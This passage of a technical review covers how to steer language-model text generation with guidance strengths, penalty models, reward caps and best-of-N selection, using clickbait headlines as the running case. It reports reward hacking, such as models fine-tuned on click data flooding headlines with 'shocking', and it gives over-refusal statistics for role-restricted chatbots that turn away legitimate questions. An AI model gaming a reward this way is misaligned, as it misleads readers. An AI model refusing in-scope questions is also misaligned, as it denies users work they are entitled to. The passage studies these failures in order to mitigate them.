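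A more basic difficulty is that the penalty model's only input is the headline. Under Aperstein and colleagues' definitions, clickbait overstates what the article supports, so the same words can be proportionate for one story and excessive for another. "Thousands flee as fire destroys town" is proportionate if thousands fled and the town burned down. Without the article, a model can learn which words usually signal exaggeration, but it can't determine whether a particular headline exaggerates. Harary and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on summaries by giving their classifier the source document along with the prefix. A headline system could do the same with the article, but its penalty model would be slower.

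### Training data that would separate the guides

Separating the attribute classifier from the penalty model requires headlines that use a device without being clickbait. The quickest way to get them would be to have the language model that wrote the clickbait write two versions of each Reuters headline, one that uses a device legitimately and one that uses it as clickbait. Both would be labelled as using the device, but only the second would be labelled as clickbait. The attribute classifier would then learn what the two versions share, and the penalty model would learn how they differ. Because the same language model would have written both, the penalty model could no longer succeed by recognising machine-written text.

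However, a language model's standard for restraint may differ from a newsroom's, so editors' decisions are a better test. Training the penalty model on engaging headlines that editors approved, paired with rejected drafts for the same stories, would fit it to a particular publication's limit. A tabloid and a wire service could each train their own penalty model and share the attribute classifier.

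Records of what readers click, most obviously those from the Upworthy experiments, could replace the device labels as a source of engagement scores. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses pairs of Upworthy headlines to test whether language models can pick the one that got more clicks, and a model trained to do this well could act as the attribute classifier. But individual pairs are noisy. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) describes two headlines for the same article, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the other with 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the second headline's 38% higher click rate to wording, but a difference of seven clicks could easily be chance. The classifier would have to learn from the whole collection, which Sudhir puts at 150,817 combinations of headline and image from 32,487 experiments.

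Clickbait also gets clicks. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2026) studies how to train language models on such experiments without making them write clickbait. When the researchers simply fine-tuned a model to prefer the winning headlines, the share of its headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, according to the abstract of *From What Works to Why It Works*, a paper from the same project. Sudhir says clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. Fine-tuning caused this reward hacking by changing the model's weights, but guiding a model with an attribute classifier trained on clicks could cause it too.

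The project's remedy was to give the model explanations of why some headlines had beaten others, as well as the results. A language model proposed explanations, such as a focus on a central character or details relevant to the audience. The researchers kept those that improved the generated headlines across the training data and included them as text during fine-tuning. Human judges preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those from ordinary fine-tuning. Clickbait and hyperbole also decreased, although nothing in the method targeted them directly. The researchers also tried penalising clickbait directly, but this failed to improve all of their measures at once. That experiment changed the model's weights, so the result may not carry over to penalties applied token by token, but it is discouraging because this is the closest available test of the idea on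 real audience data.

Reading time could help to identify excess, because readers who click on a misleading headline are likely to leave soon. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) reports a live test on a news feed with about 100 million daily users. A system that generated varied headlines and selected among them for each reader raised the click rate by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%. The paper treats the joint increase as evidence that the headlines were faithful to their articles. But if the second figure is total reading time per user, the average time per click fell slightly, because clicks grew faster. A penalty model would need the time per click for each headline. Among headlines with many clicks, those with short visits could then serve as examples of excess, and those with long visits as examples of legitimate engagement. Some of these labels would be wrong, since readers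 also leave early when an article is brief or badly written.

### A negative prompt as the penalty

A prompt can replace a trained penalty model, and the choice of prompt changes both the main effect of guidance and its side effects. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the two-prompt form of classifier-free guidance to make chatbots follow unusual instructions. They contrasted the desired system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with a second one. On their scale, a strength of 0 is ordinary prompting, so a strength of 2 corresponds to 3 on Sanchez and colleagues' scale.

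The OffTopicEval test assigns a chatbot a specialist role, such as medical assistant, with instructions to refuse questions outside its field. Dong and colleagues used 50 legitimate and 50 off-topic questions in each of 21 fields. With ordinary prompting, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.9% of the legitimate questions but refused only 17.9% of the off-topic ones.

They compared two contrasting prompts. The default prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant. The negative prompt described the fault, an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. The table gives the results at a strength of 2, in percent.

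| Model | Legitimate answered: no contrast | Default | Negative | Off-topic refused: no contrast | Default | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 43.9 | 97.1 | 17.9 | 80.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 25.1 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 86.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 88.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 33.1 | 59.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90.4 | 73.1 | 93.6 | 51.9 | 78.6 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.3 | 61.0 | 93.8 | 50.3 | 77.2 | 54.0 |

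The default contrast amplified refusal too much. Every model refused more off-topic questions but also more legitimate ones, and Llama refused most of the questions it was supposed to answer. With the negative prompt, the models answered nearly as many legitimate questions as before, or more, but refusals of off-topic questions rose less.

The negative prompt keeps its advantage when refusal rates are similar, so weaker guidance alone doesn't explain it. Qwen 2.5 14B refused 46.5% of off-topic questions with both the default contrast at a strength of 1 and the negative contrast at 2, but it answered 83.8% of legitimate questions with the default contrast and 92.9% with the negative one. Llama refused 60.6% of off-topic questions and answered 72.5% of legitimate ones with the default contrast, compared with 62.8% and 96.2% with the negative contrast.

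Qwen 2.5 7B is an exception. It refused fewer off-topic questions with the negative prompt than with no contrast, so the prompt mainly made it more likely to answer any question.

The negative prompt also did badly on off-topic questions disguised to trick the model into answering, although Dong and colleagues write that its benefit is particularly evident there. At a strength of 2, four of the five models refused fewer disguised questions than with no contrast. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, fell from 44.7% to 35.1%. Llama's refusals rose, but only from 1.4% to 3.5%. The default contrast raised refusals in all five models, to 67.3% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 30.4% for Llama. On a combined score that balances acceptance against both kinds of refusal, the best default setting beat the best negative setting by 7 to 10 points in the three largest models. The negative prompt is therefore the better choice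 for an operator whose users mostly ask honest questions, and the default contrast for one who expects attempts to get round the rules.

Dong and colleagues don't explain why acceptance improved. Contrast can make a model answer legitimate questions more often only if refusals of those questions are relatively more likely under the negative prompt than under the wanted one. That is odd for a prompt about answering everything. Mentioning a role may itself have made refusals more likely.

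The negative prompt penalises the opposite of the wanted behaviour, but the excess here is an assistant that refuses questions within its own field, which neither contrasting prompt describes. An operator could restrain these refusals directly by subtracting a third prediction, made from a prompt for an overcautious assistant. The headline system could similarly contrast a prompt for lively, accurate headlines with a prompt for clickbait, instead of using its BERT penalty model. Both prompts describe engaging headlines, so much of what they share would cancel out in the subtraction, leaving mainly the difference between restraint and excess.

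No training data would be necessary, but the model would have to be able to detect clickbait. Nofar and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task in 2025, using prompts alone, and the models had F1 scores of only 0.40 to 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for a fine-tuned BERT. The test used synthetic clickbait similar to BERT's training data, which favoured BERT, and newer models may do better. An operator could check whether the base model is accurate enough by having it label a few hundred headlines that editors had already accepted or rejected.

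## When a penalty sets a limit and when it only reduces the push

The fixed penalty weight in Aperstein and colleagues' headline system makes an exaggerated word less likely, but it doesn't set a maximum level of clickbait, and a higher guidance strength can make the word likely again. An editor who wants to keep clickbait below a certain level needs a penalty of a different shape or a ceiling on the attribute score.

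### How stronger guidance cancels a fixed penalty

The headline in the earlier example can continue with "reports", "reveals" or "shocking", and the engagement score is the logarithm of the classifier's probability. Suppose a penalty model now scores the three words 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9 for clickbait.

| | reports | reveals | shocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 3, no penalty | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
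| Strength 3, penalty weight 2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Strength 6, no penalty | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Strength 6, penalty weight 2 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Strength 6, excluding words that score above 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The penalty cuts the odds of "shocking" against "reveals" to about a quarter at any guidance strength. Each extra unit of strength multiplies those odds by 1.5, so three and a half more units cancel the penalty. At a strength of 10, "shocking" has a probability of 0.83 even with the penalty. Excluding every word with a clickbait score above 0.5 keeps the probability of "shocking" at zero at any strength.

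A penalty weight of about 3.9 would bring "shocking" back to 0.20 at a strength of 6, but only for these words after this prefix. Another pair of words with the same engagement scores but a smaller gap in clickbait scores would need a larger weight, so a fixed weight restrains some headlines more than others.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to fixed penalties in training. They argue that a penalty weight sets the trade-off between two goals and only indirectly determines the level each one reaches. Sometimes no weight gives the level the designer wants. Their example is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below a limit such as 0.5. With a fixed penalty on sin(x), any weight below 1 gives sin(x) = 1, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives sin(x) = 0, which lowers sin(x) far more than the limit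 requires.

If the system always picks the most likely word, raising the penalty weight can change its choice abruptly. At a guidance strength of 6, the choice switches from "shocking" to "reveals" at a weight of about 1.9. If the system instead samples words from its probability distribution, the probability of "shocking" falls smoothly as the weight rises, so a large enough weight can keep it below any limit above zero. The weight needed still varies with the prefix.

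### Four shapes compared

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only when a limit is broken. Such a penalty is one of several alternatives to the linear penalty. In the formulas below, c is the clickbait score, a is the attribute score and t is a threshold.

| Shape | Formula | Benefit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | Subtract weight × c | Simple, with no threshold to choose | Also penalises mild words, and stronger guidance overcomes it |
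| Penalty above a threshold | Subtract weight × max(0, c − t) | Leaves acceptable words alone | Stronger guidance still overcomes it |
| Hard exclusion | Remove the word if c > t | Holds at any guidance strength | One wrong score removes a good word, and sometimes no word is left |
| Attribute score that levels off | Add strength × min(a, ceiling) | Extreme words gain nothing over moderately engaging ones | Can't tell good from excellent, and doesn't detect excess |

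The next table shows the probability of "shocking" under each. The threshold penalty has a weight of 4.5, so that it takes the same amount from "shocking" as the linear penalty. The ceiling treats any engagement probability above 0.6 as 0.6.

| | Strength 3 | Strength 6 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, weight 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Penalty above 0.5, weight 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
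| Exclusion above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engagement levels off at 0.6, no penalty | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Engagement levels off at 0.6, linear penalty, weight 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The threshold penalty does slightly better than the linear one because it doesn't penalize "reveals", but strong guidance still overcomes it. With the ceiling, "shocking" and "reveals" get the same engagement score, so guidance can't change the odds between them. The base model makes "reveals" three times as likely as "shocking", so the probability of "shocking" can't rise above one quarter. The last row combines the ceiling with the linear penalty. The penalty keeps its full effect at every guidance strength because guidance no longer favors "shocking" over "reveals".

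Hard exclusion is the only one of the four that guarantees a limit on the clickbait score. If the penalty model scores the whole headline so far and the system applies the rule at every step, the finished headline can't score above 0.5. But the guarantee covers only the penalty model's score, so clickbait that the model fails to recognise, such as a rhetorical question, can still get through. Scores for the first few words are also unreliable, so a strict threshold can reject good openings. The system needs a fallback for when every candidate fails, such as going back a few words or taking the candidate with the lowest score.

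Excluding some words does not stop guidance from distorting the probabilities of the rest. At a strength of 6, "reveals" has almost all the probability, so the headline loses variety. Guidance can still make the headline less fluent by favoring words with low clickbait scores.

### Self-debiasing: a one-sided penalty

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, built a threshold penalty that needs no trained penalty model. At each step, GPT-2 XL predicts the next word twice, once from the text so far and once from the same text with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat". If the introduction doesn't make a word more likely, the word escapes the penalty. Otherwise the system multiplies its probability by

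exp(−λ × (probability with the introduction − probability without it))

and then renormalises. In the terms of the general formula, λ is the penalty weight and the penalty score is the rise in probability, or zero if there is no rise. To penalise several attributes at once, the system runs one introduction for each and uses the largest rise.

Suppose the introduction raises a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.05. With λ at 10 the word keeps 74% of its probability, and with λ at 100 it keeps 5%. The rule depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so it barely affects rare words. A word that rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, still keeps 91% with λ at 100. DExperts uses ratios instead, so it would treat a tenfold rise the same for rare and common words.

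The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two words it doesn't apply to, but a linear penalty can. In the headline example, a linear penalty with a strength of 3 lowers the odds of "reveals" against "reports" from 13.5 to 10, which makes the headline duller even though neither word is clickbait.

The simplest version of the rule would give every word that becomes more likely a probability of zero. Schick and colleagues softened it so that they could measure perplexity, which becomes infinite if even one word that actually comes next has zero probability. For the same reason, they limited the reduction in any word's probability to a factor of 100 before renormalising.

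The test used 1,225 openings known to provoke toxic text. An automatic rating service checked the continuations for six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity. The percentages below are averages over the six attributes. Perplexity here measures how well the adjusted model predicts Wikipedia articles, so it shows side effects on ordinary text.

| | Texts with the unwanted attribute | Perplexity |
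|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Ban on 403 words | 27.2% | not given |
| Ban and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 22.2% | not given |

People also judged continuations of 100 of the openings, with λ at 100. On average, they found the unwanted attributes in 12.7% of the self-debiased texts and 25.2% of the ordinary ones. They rated 87.0% of the self-debiased texts as fluent, compared with 83.3% of the ordinary ones, so the higher perplexity didn't come with any loss of fluency they noticed.

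The banned-word list is a hard exclusion, so none of its 403 words could appear. More than a quarter of the texts still had the unwanted attribute, because inoffensive words can add up to a threat. The list also blocks its words where they are harmless. Self-debiasing judges each word only by what comes before it, and Schick and colleagues found that it often suppressed harmless words too. Some bad text also got through. In one of their examples with λ at 10, the model wrote the same death threat with and without the penalty.

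In these tests, only the base model's own tendencies and the opening pulled the text toward toxicity. In a headline system, an engagement classifier also raises the odds of many of the words that the penalty makes less likely. If each unit of guidance strength multiplied a word's odds by 1.5, as it does for "shocking" against "reveals", about 11 units would offset even the penalty's maximum hundredfold reduction.

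### Putting a ceiling on the attribute score

The alternative is to limit the pull itself. Much of the evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model's weights to earn a high reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a capped reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They subtract the reward of a reference response from the reward of each response and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

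They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with several versions of the reward. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with one that had not gone through this stage of training. After an adjustment for length, the model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of the comparisons and the one trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%. Rescaling rewards to lie between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%.

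However, a limit alone was not enough. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their average gave 0.0%, possibly because the average rose during training and raised the limit with it. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking.

These results may carry over only partly to guidance. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the critic, a second network that predicts rewards during training and becomes unstable when they are very large. The sigmoid helped less with a training algorithm that, like guidance, has no critic.

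Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested a ceiling during generation. They guided the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ARGS, which uses a reward model for complete texts to score unfinished ones, and always took the highest-scoring token. The reward model scored answers to 1,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unguided ones. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as good.

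At a guidance strength of 0.5, reward hacking did not occur even without a cap on the reward. At higher strengths, up to 2, the reward kept rising without a cap, but the win-tie rate fell below 40%, meaning that GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer more than 60% of the time. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the average reward but raised the win-tie rate at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, reward hacking did not occur at any strength tested.

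This is the most direct evidence that a ceiling helps token-level guidance. It comes from one base model and one judge. The ceiling applied to general helpfulness, and there was no separate penalty for excess.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the guided text can move from the base model. If every score lies between 0 and a ceiling, then

KL divergence over the whole text ≤ number of tokens × guidance strength × ceiling

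Guidance can add at most strength × ceiling to the log-probability of any token, and these additions build up over the text, so the limit is the number of tokens × strength × ceiling. Doubling the strength while halving the ceiling leaves it unchanged, and longer texts can drift further. But the limit is very loose. For 128 tokens, a strength of 0.5 and a ceiling of 2, it is 128, which would allow a text to become e¹²⁸ times as likely as before. The limit also doesn't cover a classifier's log-probability, which has no lower bound.

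### The best score under a ceiling

A plain cap gives every response above the ceiling the same score and leaves the other scores unchanged. Wang and colleagues ask whether a different score within the same limits would do better. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The designer chooses a score between 0 and the ceiling for each complete response, and the language model then shifts its probabilities toward high scores in the usual way. The designer wants the highest average true reward, but may give the language model scores that differ from the true reward.

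The best scoring rule gives the ceiling score to every response whose true reward is above a threshold and zero to every response below it. The threshold equals the guided model's average true reward. Raising one response's score takes probability away from all the others, which improves the average only if that response is better than the current average.

In the paper's example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values them at 1 and 2. With those values as scores and a guidance strength of 1, the neutral response rises to only 23%. With scores of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%, and the user's average reward goes from 1.23 to 1.69. When there are only two responses, changing the scores this way is the same as tripling the guidance strength. When there are several good responses, the threshold differs from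 stronger guidance because it promotes all of them equally.

A threshold can't detect excess by itself, so the reward must include the penalty before the designer applies the threshold. Suppose the three headline words are complete responses, with a strength of 3 and a ceiling of 1. If the true reward is engagement alone (0.2, 0.6 and 0.9), only "shocking" beats the average, and its probability rises to 0.69, compared with 0.34 when the raw scores guide the model. If the true reward is engagement minus clickbait (0.15, 0.4 and 0), only "reveals" beats the average. Its probability is then 0.90, and the probability of "shocking" falls to 0.01.

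Wang and colleagues smooth the step into a sigmoid, because with a hard threshold a slight change in the reward can reverse a score. They estimate the threshold from ten samples for each prompt, or from the ten most likely next tokens when they guide with ARGS. With a high ceiling, making the sigmoid too steep lowered the average reward, because a few tokens got a very large bonus and the rest got none.

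They compared the versions on Reddit questions, again with Qwen3. One set of tests used ARGS and the other used Controlled Decoding, whose scorer predicts the final reward from unfinished text. The figures are average rewards.

| | ARGS | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Guided, no cap | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Guided, plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth threshold at the average reward of the samples | 3.30 | 3.18 |
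| Smooth threshold at the calculated optimum | 3.40 | 3.37 |

With Controlled Decoding, the plain cap removed nearly all the benefit of guidance because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it erased the differences among the better responses. The cap had almost no effect with ARGS.

This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the cap prevented reward hacking at high strengths. The comparison in the table used the best strengths the researchers could find before reward hacking or broken text set in. At those strengths the cap had little to prevent, so the comparison mainly showed its drawback. A plain cap is therefore more useful for protecting against a strength that is too high than for improving results at a well-chosen one.

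The same reward model guided the text and graded it, so the table can't rule out reward hacking. Other checks support the smooth threshold. When a different reward model graded the text, the threshold beat unshaped guidance in all three tests, though one margin was tiny (−4.52 against −4.58). On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 rated the threshold's answers at least as good as those from unshaped guidance in 75% of comparisons with ARGS and 64% with Controlled Decoding. Ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The paper reports no GPT-4 comparison between the threshold and the plain cap.

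### Limiting how much more likely a text can become

A designer can also limit the change in probability directly, by preventing guidance from making any response more than M times as likely as it was under the base model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, worked out the best policy under such a rule, which is again a threshold. The system samples only from the top 1/M of the base model's responses, ranked by score. If M is 10, it draws from the top tenth, and each of those responses becomes ten times as likely. This policy is best because it gives the highest-scoring responses as much probability as the rule allows, and multiplying the top tenth's probability by ten brings its total to 1.

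Sriraman and Block maximise the average score minus a penalty, which is a coefficient times the probability that responses receive beyond a limit of M times their original share. If the score has a maximum and the coefficient is at least that large, moving probability past the limit can never raise the average score by more than it raises the penalty. The best policy therefore stays within the limit. With a smaller coefficient, the solution can be more complicated.

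The proof also assumes a single fixed prompt, complete responses, scores between zero and a known maximum, and an M of at least 2. It further assumes that the system breaks ties at the threshold at random, so that the selected responses make up exactly 1/M of the base model's probability.

To apply the rule approximately, the system generates N responses and picks one at random from the top N/M. With 100 responses and M at 10, it picks from the best ten. Best-of-N also generates N responses but always keeps the one with the highest score. Generating more responses makes best-of-N more likely to find one that the scorer overrates. Sriraman and Block prove a guarantee about how often the response chosen by their rule beats one from the base model. With M fixed, this guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. It depends on how well the scorer ranks pairs of the base model's typical responses.

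The proof doesn't extend to token-level guidance, though a system could impose the same kind of limit at each step. If M is 2, "shocking" could not rise above 0.20, twice its original probability, at any guidance strength. But the limits multiply across tokens, so a 12-token headline could still become 4,096 times as likely.

A ratio limit also defines what is acceptable relative to the base model. If the base model had given "shocking" a probability of 0.40, the same rule would allow up to 0.80. If headlines are scored on engagement alone, the top tenth of a batch will contain most of the clickbait. A system that works with complete headlines can discard those above a clickbait threshold, then choose at random among the most engaging that remain.

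## Setting the guidance strength and the penalty weight

Designers often choose the guidance strength and the penalty weight by hand, as Aperstein and colleagues did for their headlines. A more reliable procedure has five steps:

1. Put the attribute score and the penalty score on comparable scales.
2. With no penalty, raise the guidance strength until independent ratings stop improving.
3. Decide how much excess is acceptable.
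4. Find the smallest penalty weight that keeps the excess within that level.
5. Check both settings on new prompts.

The order matters because the right penalty weight depends on the scales, the strength and the limit. Most of the research behind these steps is about choosing among finished texts, so token-level guidance needs extra checks along the way.

### Putting the scores on comparable scales

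Guidance depends on how scores differ between candidates at the same step. If engagement scores typically differ by 0.3 and clickbait scores by 0.05, equal multipliers give the clickbait penalty only a sixth of the influence of the engagement score. The simplest remedy is to divide each score by its typical spread among candidates at the same position, measured over a few hundred prefixes. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used this kind of spread to scale the scores of candidate actions for a robot.

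Dividing a scorer's output by a constant doesn't change which results are possible, because changing the weight would have the same effect. But it gives a weight of 1 roughly the same meaning for every scorer, so a designer who replaces the penalty model doesn't have to tune the weight from scratch.

Curved transformations do change the results. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtract a reference value from each reward and take the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference. A reward 2 below the reference becomes −2.13, one equal to it −0.69, one 2 above it −0.13 and one 4 above it −0.02. Fixing a bad fault therefore raises the total far more than improving something already good. The sum of several transformed rewards corresponds to the probability that a text is good in every measured respect, so excellence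 in one respect can't easily make up for failure in another. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be both helpful and harmless, the transformation gave substantially better results than raw rewards. For a penalty, the designer would first reverse the sign of the score, so that "good" means "not clickbait".

### How far to raise the strength

When we choose the text with the highest score, that score may owe more to the scorer's error than to the text, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) works out when the loss from such errors outweighs the benefit of choosing by score.

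They rank the base model's texts by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-N selects a text at percentile u with density N × u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. If q(u) is the true quality of texts at that percentile, then

average true quality = ∫ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

In the paper's simplest example, quality rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, average quality is 0.19 for a single sample and 0.68 for the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 samples, but only 0.27 for the highest-scoring of 100, even though the average score keeps rising.

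Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as selection gets stronger. Quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. Which one occurs depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at the two ends of the scale. They also state that quality can change direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality.

That last claim is too strong. Suppose texts are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-N then picks a good text 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with about 45 and 63% with 1,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result: as N grows, average quality can't switch between rising and falling more often than quality does as the score percentile rises. If quality has a single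 peak across score percentiles, average quality also has a single peak as N grows.

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues built on their theory, looks for the peak by finding where the slope of average quality is zero. For best-of-N, it solves for the N at which

average of q(u) × (1/N + ln u) over the selected texts = 0

It can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N texts at random with probability proportional to exp(strength × score). Average quality peaks at the strength where quality and score have zero covariance among the texts the method is likely to select. More strength helps as long as the higher-scoring texts still tend to be better, but past the peak they tend to be worse. The same condition applies to the guidance formula when it reweights whole texts, because the change in average quality per unit of strength equals this covariance.

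HedgeTune needs a set of the base model's texts, each with two scores, one from the guiding model and one that stands in for true quality. The quality score can come from people, a stronger but slower reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a test of correctness. The designer collects these scores once and doesn't need the base model's probabilities. A designer who can't get quality scores has to try several settings and compare the results.

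In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the score among the top few percent. Even with only the top 5% wrong, soft best-of-N at the tuned strength gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Several of the small models led to reward hacking, and tuning N or the strength recovered the peak true reward. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, using no guidance worked best.

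### How often quality turns down

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one of those models, Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when the model chose the best of 2 responses and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose the best of 32. With three others, any selection by score did worse than picking at random.

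The type of error explains some of the difference. If a scorer's errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on quality, a larger N never hurts. If very large errors are fairly common, the highest scores become almost unrelated to quality as N grows, and best-of-N ends up no better than a random choice. Bell-shaped errors can make it worse than a random choice if they are largest for the worst texts.

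A scorer can be accurate on average but unreliable on the texts it scores highest. With 64 samples, about half of the selected texts come from the top 1% of scores, and a fault confined to that 1% barely affects average accuracy. Results for a small number of samples, N, therefore can't show that a larger N is safe, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating beyond the number of responses tested.

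Results on a single benchmark can also conflict. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N grew. Gui and colleagues found no clear fall on the same benchmark with four reward models and up to 256 answers per problem. The outcome depends on the scorer as well as the task, so a strength that is safe for one attribute classifier may be too high for another. As a partial remedy, *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of responses unlike those the reward model usually sees. With that correction, accuracy kept improving as N grew.

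### A sweep for token-level guidance

HedgeTune can't set the strength of token-level guidance directly. Its formulas apply to choosing among texts that the base model wrote without guidance, but token-level guidance leads the model to prefixes it would rarely reach on its own. The designer therefore has to generate new texts at each strength.

A reasonable sweep starts at zero and doubles the strength from 0.5 to 16, using the same few hundred prompts each time. People or an unrelated model rate how well each text shows the attribute and how well it reads. They should ignore excess, which the penalty is meant to correct, because counting it here would lead to a low strength. If several strengths get similar ratings, the lowest is the safest choice, because text quality can collapse suddenly at higher ones. For methods that vary the strength from token to token, the sweep sets the overall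 multiplier.

The covariance condition still works as a rough warning. If the higher-scoring texts at a given strength get worse ratings than the lower-scoring ones, the strength is probably past the peak. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that an intermediate strength gives the lowest error. The best strength in that model is lower when the scorer is less accurate.

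The designer should also decide what counts as better before starting. Sriraman and Block prove that some methods designed to raise average quality are suboptimal when the goal is to win as many comparisons as possible.

### Choosing the acceptable level of excess

After the guidance strength is set, the next choice is how much excess to allow. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people often pursue one main goal and ask only that everything else be good enough. Its system, SITAlign, maximises one score and requires each of the others to reach a threshold.

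To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers had the chatbot Zephyr-7B answer safety prompts from a public collection 20 times each. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. GPT-4 rated more than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 as harmless, so pushing scores much higher would bring little benefit.

An editor could set a limit on clickbait in the same way. The base model would write several hundred headlines, the penalty model would score them, and editors would mark each as acceptable or not. If the editors accept 95% of headlines scoring below 0.4 but only 70% of those scoring between 0.4 and 0.5, then 0.4 is a sensible limit. A newspaper with a different audience could use the same penalty model but set a different limit.

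To guide the base model, SITAlign estimates at each token how the text would score if it continued from each of ten candidates, then calculates how heavily to weight each requirement. Calculating the weights exactly every time would be too slow, so it uses an approximation that is most accurate when the weights are small.

The researchers tested SITAlign on three pairs of goals: helpfulness and harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the source. GPT-4 compared the guided answers with those of an ordinary model. For the second goal in each pair, SITAlign only had to match or beat that model in half the comparisons. The researchers also tested MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's in the harmlessness test and about 10% higher in the humour test, but MOD did better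 on the second goal. Raising SITAlign's thresholds improved performance on the second goal a little before it levelled off, but reduced helpfulness.

The results show that a designer can trade unneeded harmlessness for helpfulness, but not that a threshold works better than a well-chosen weight. MOD was more harmless than the test required, and a smaller weight on harmlessness might have closed some of the gap. The threshold is also looser than it appears, because SITAlign requires only that the expected score reach −12. GPT-4 approved more than 90% of individual answers that scored above −12, but many answers can still score below −12 when the average meets the threshold.

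### Turning the limit into a penalty weight

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the weight from the limit. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for the wanted property and a cost model c for the unwanted one. It starts from this problem:

maximise: average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model
subject to: average cost ≤ limit

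The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the text must stay close to the base model. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a deduction of λ per unit of cost, so each text gets the score r − λc. The solution multiplies a text's base probability by exp((r − λc) / β) and renormalises. In the general formula, the guidance strength is therefore 1/β and the penalty weight is λ/β, so λ is the penalty weight divided by the guidance strength. The headline system's hand-set guidance strength of 0.5 and penalty weight of 1 correspond to a λ of 2.

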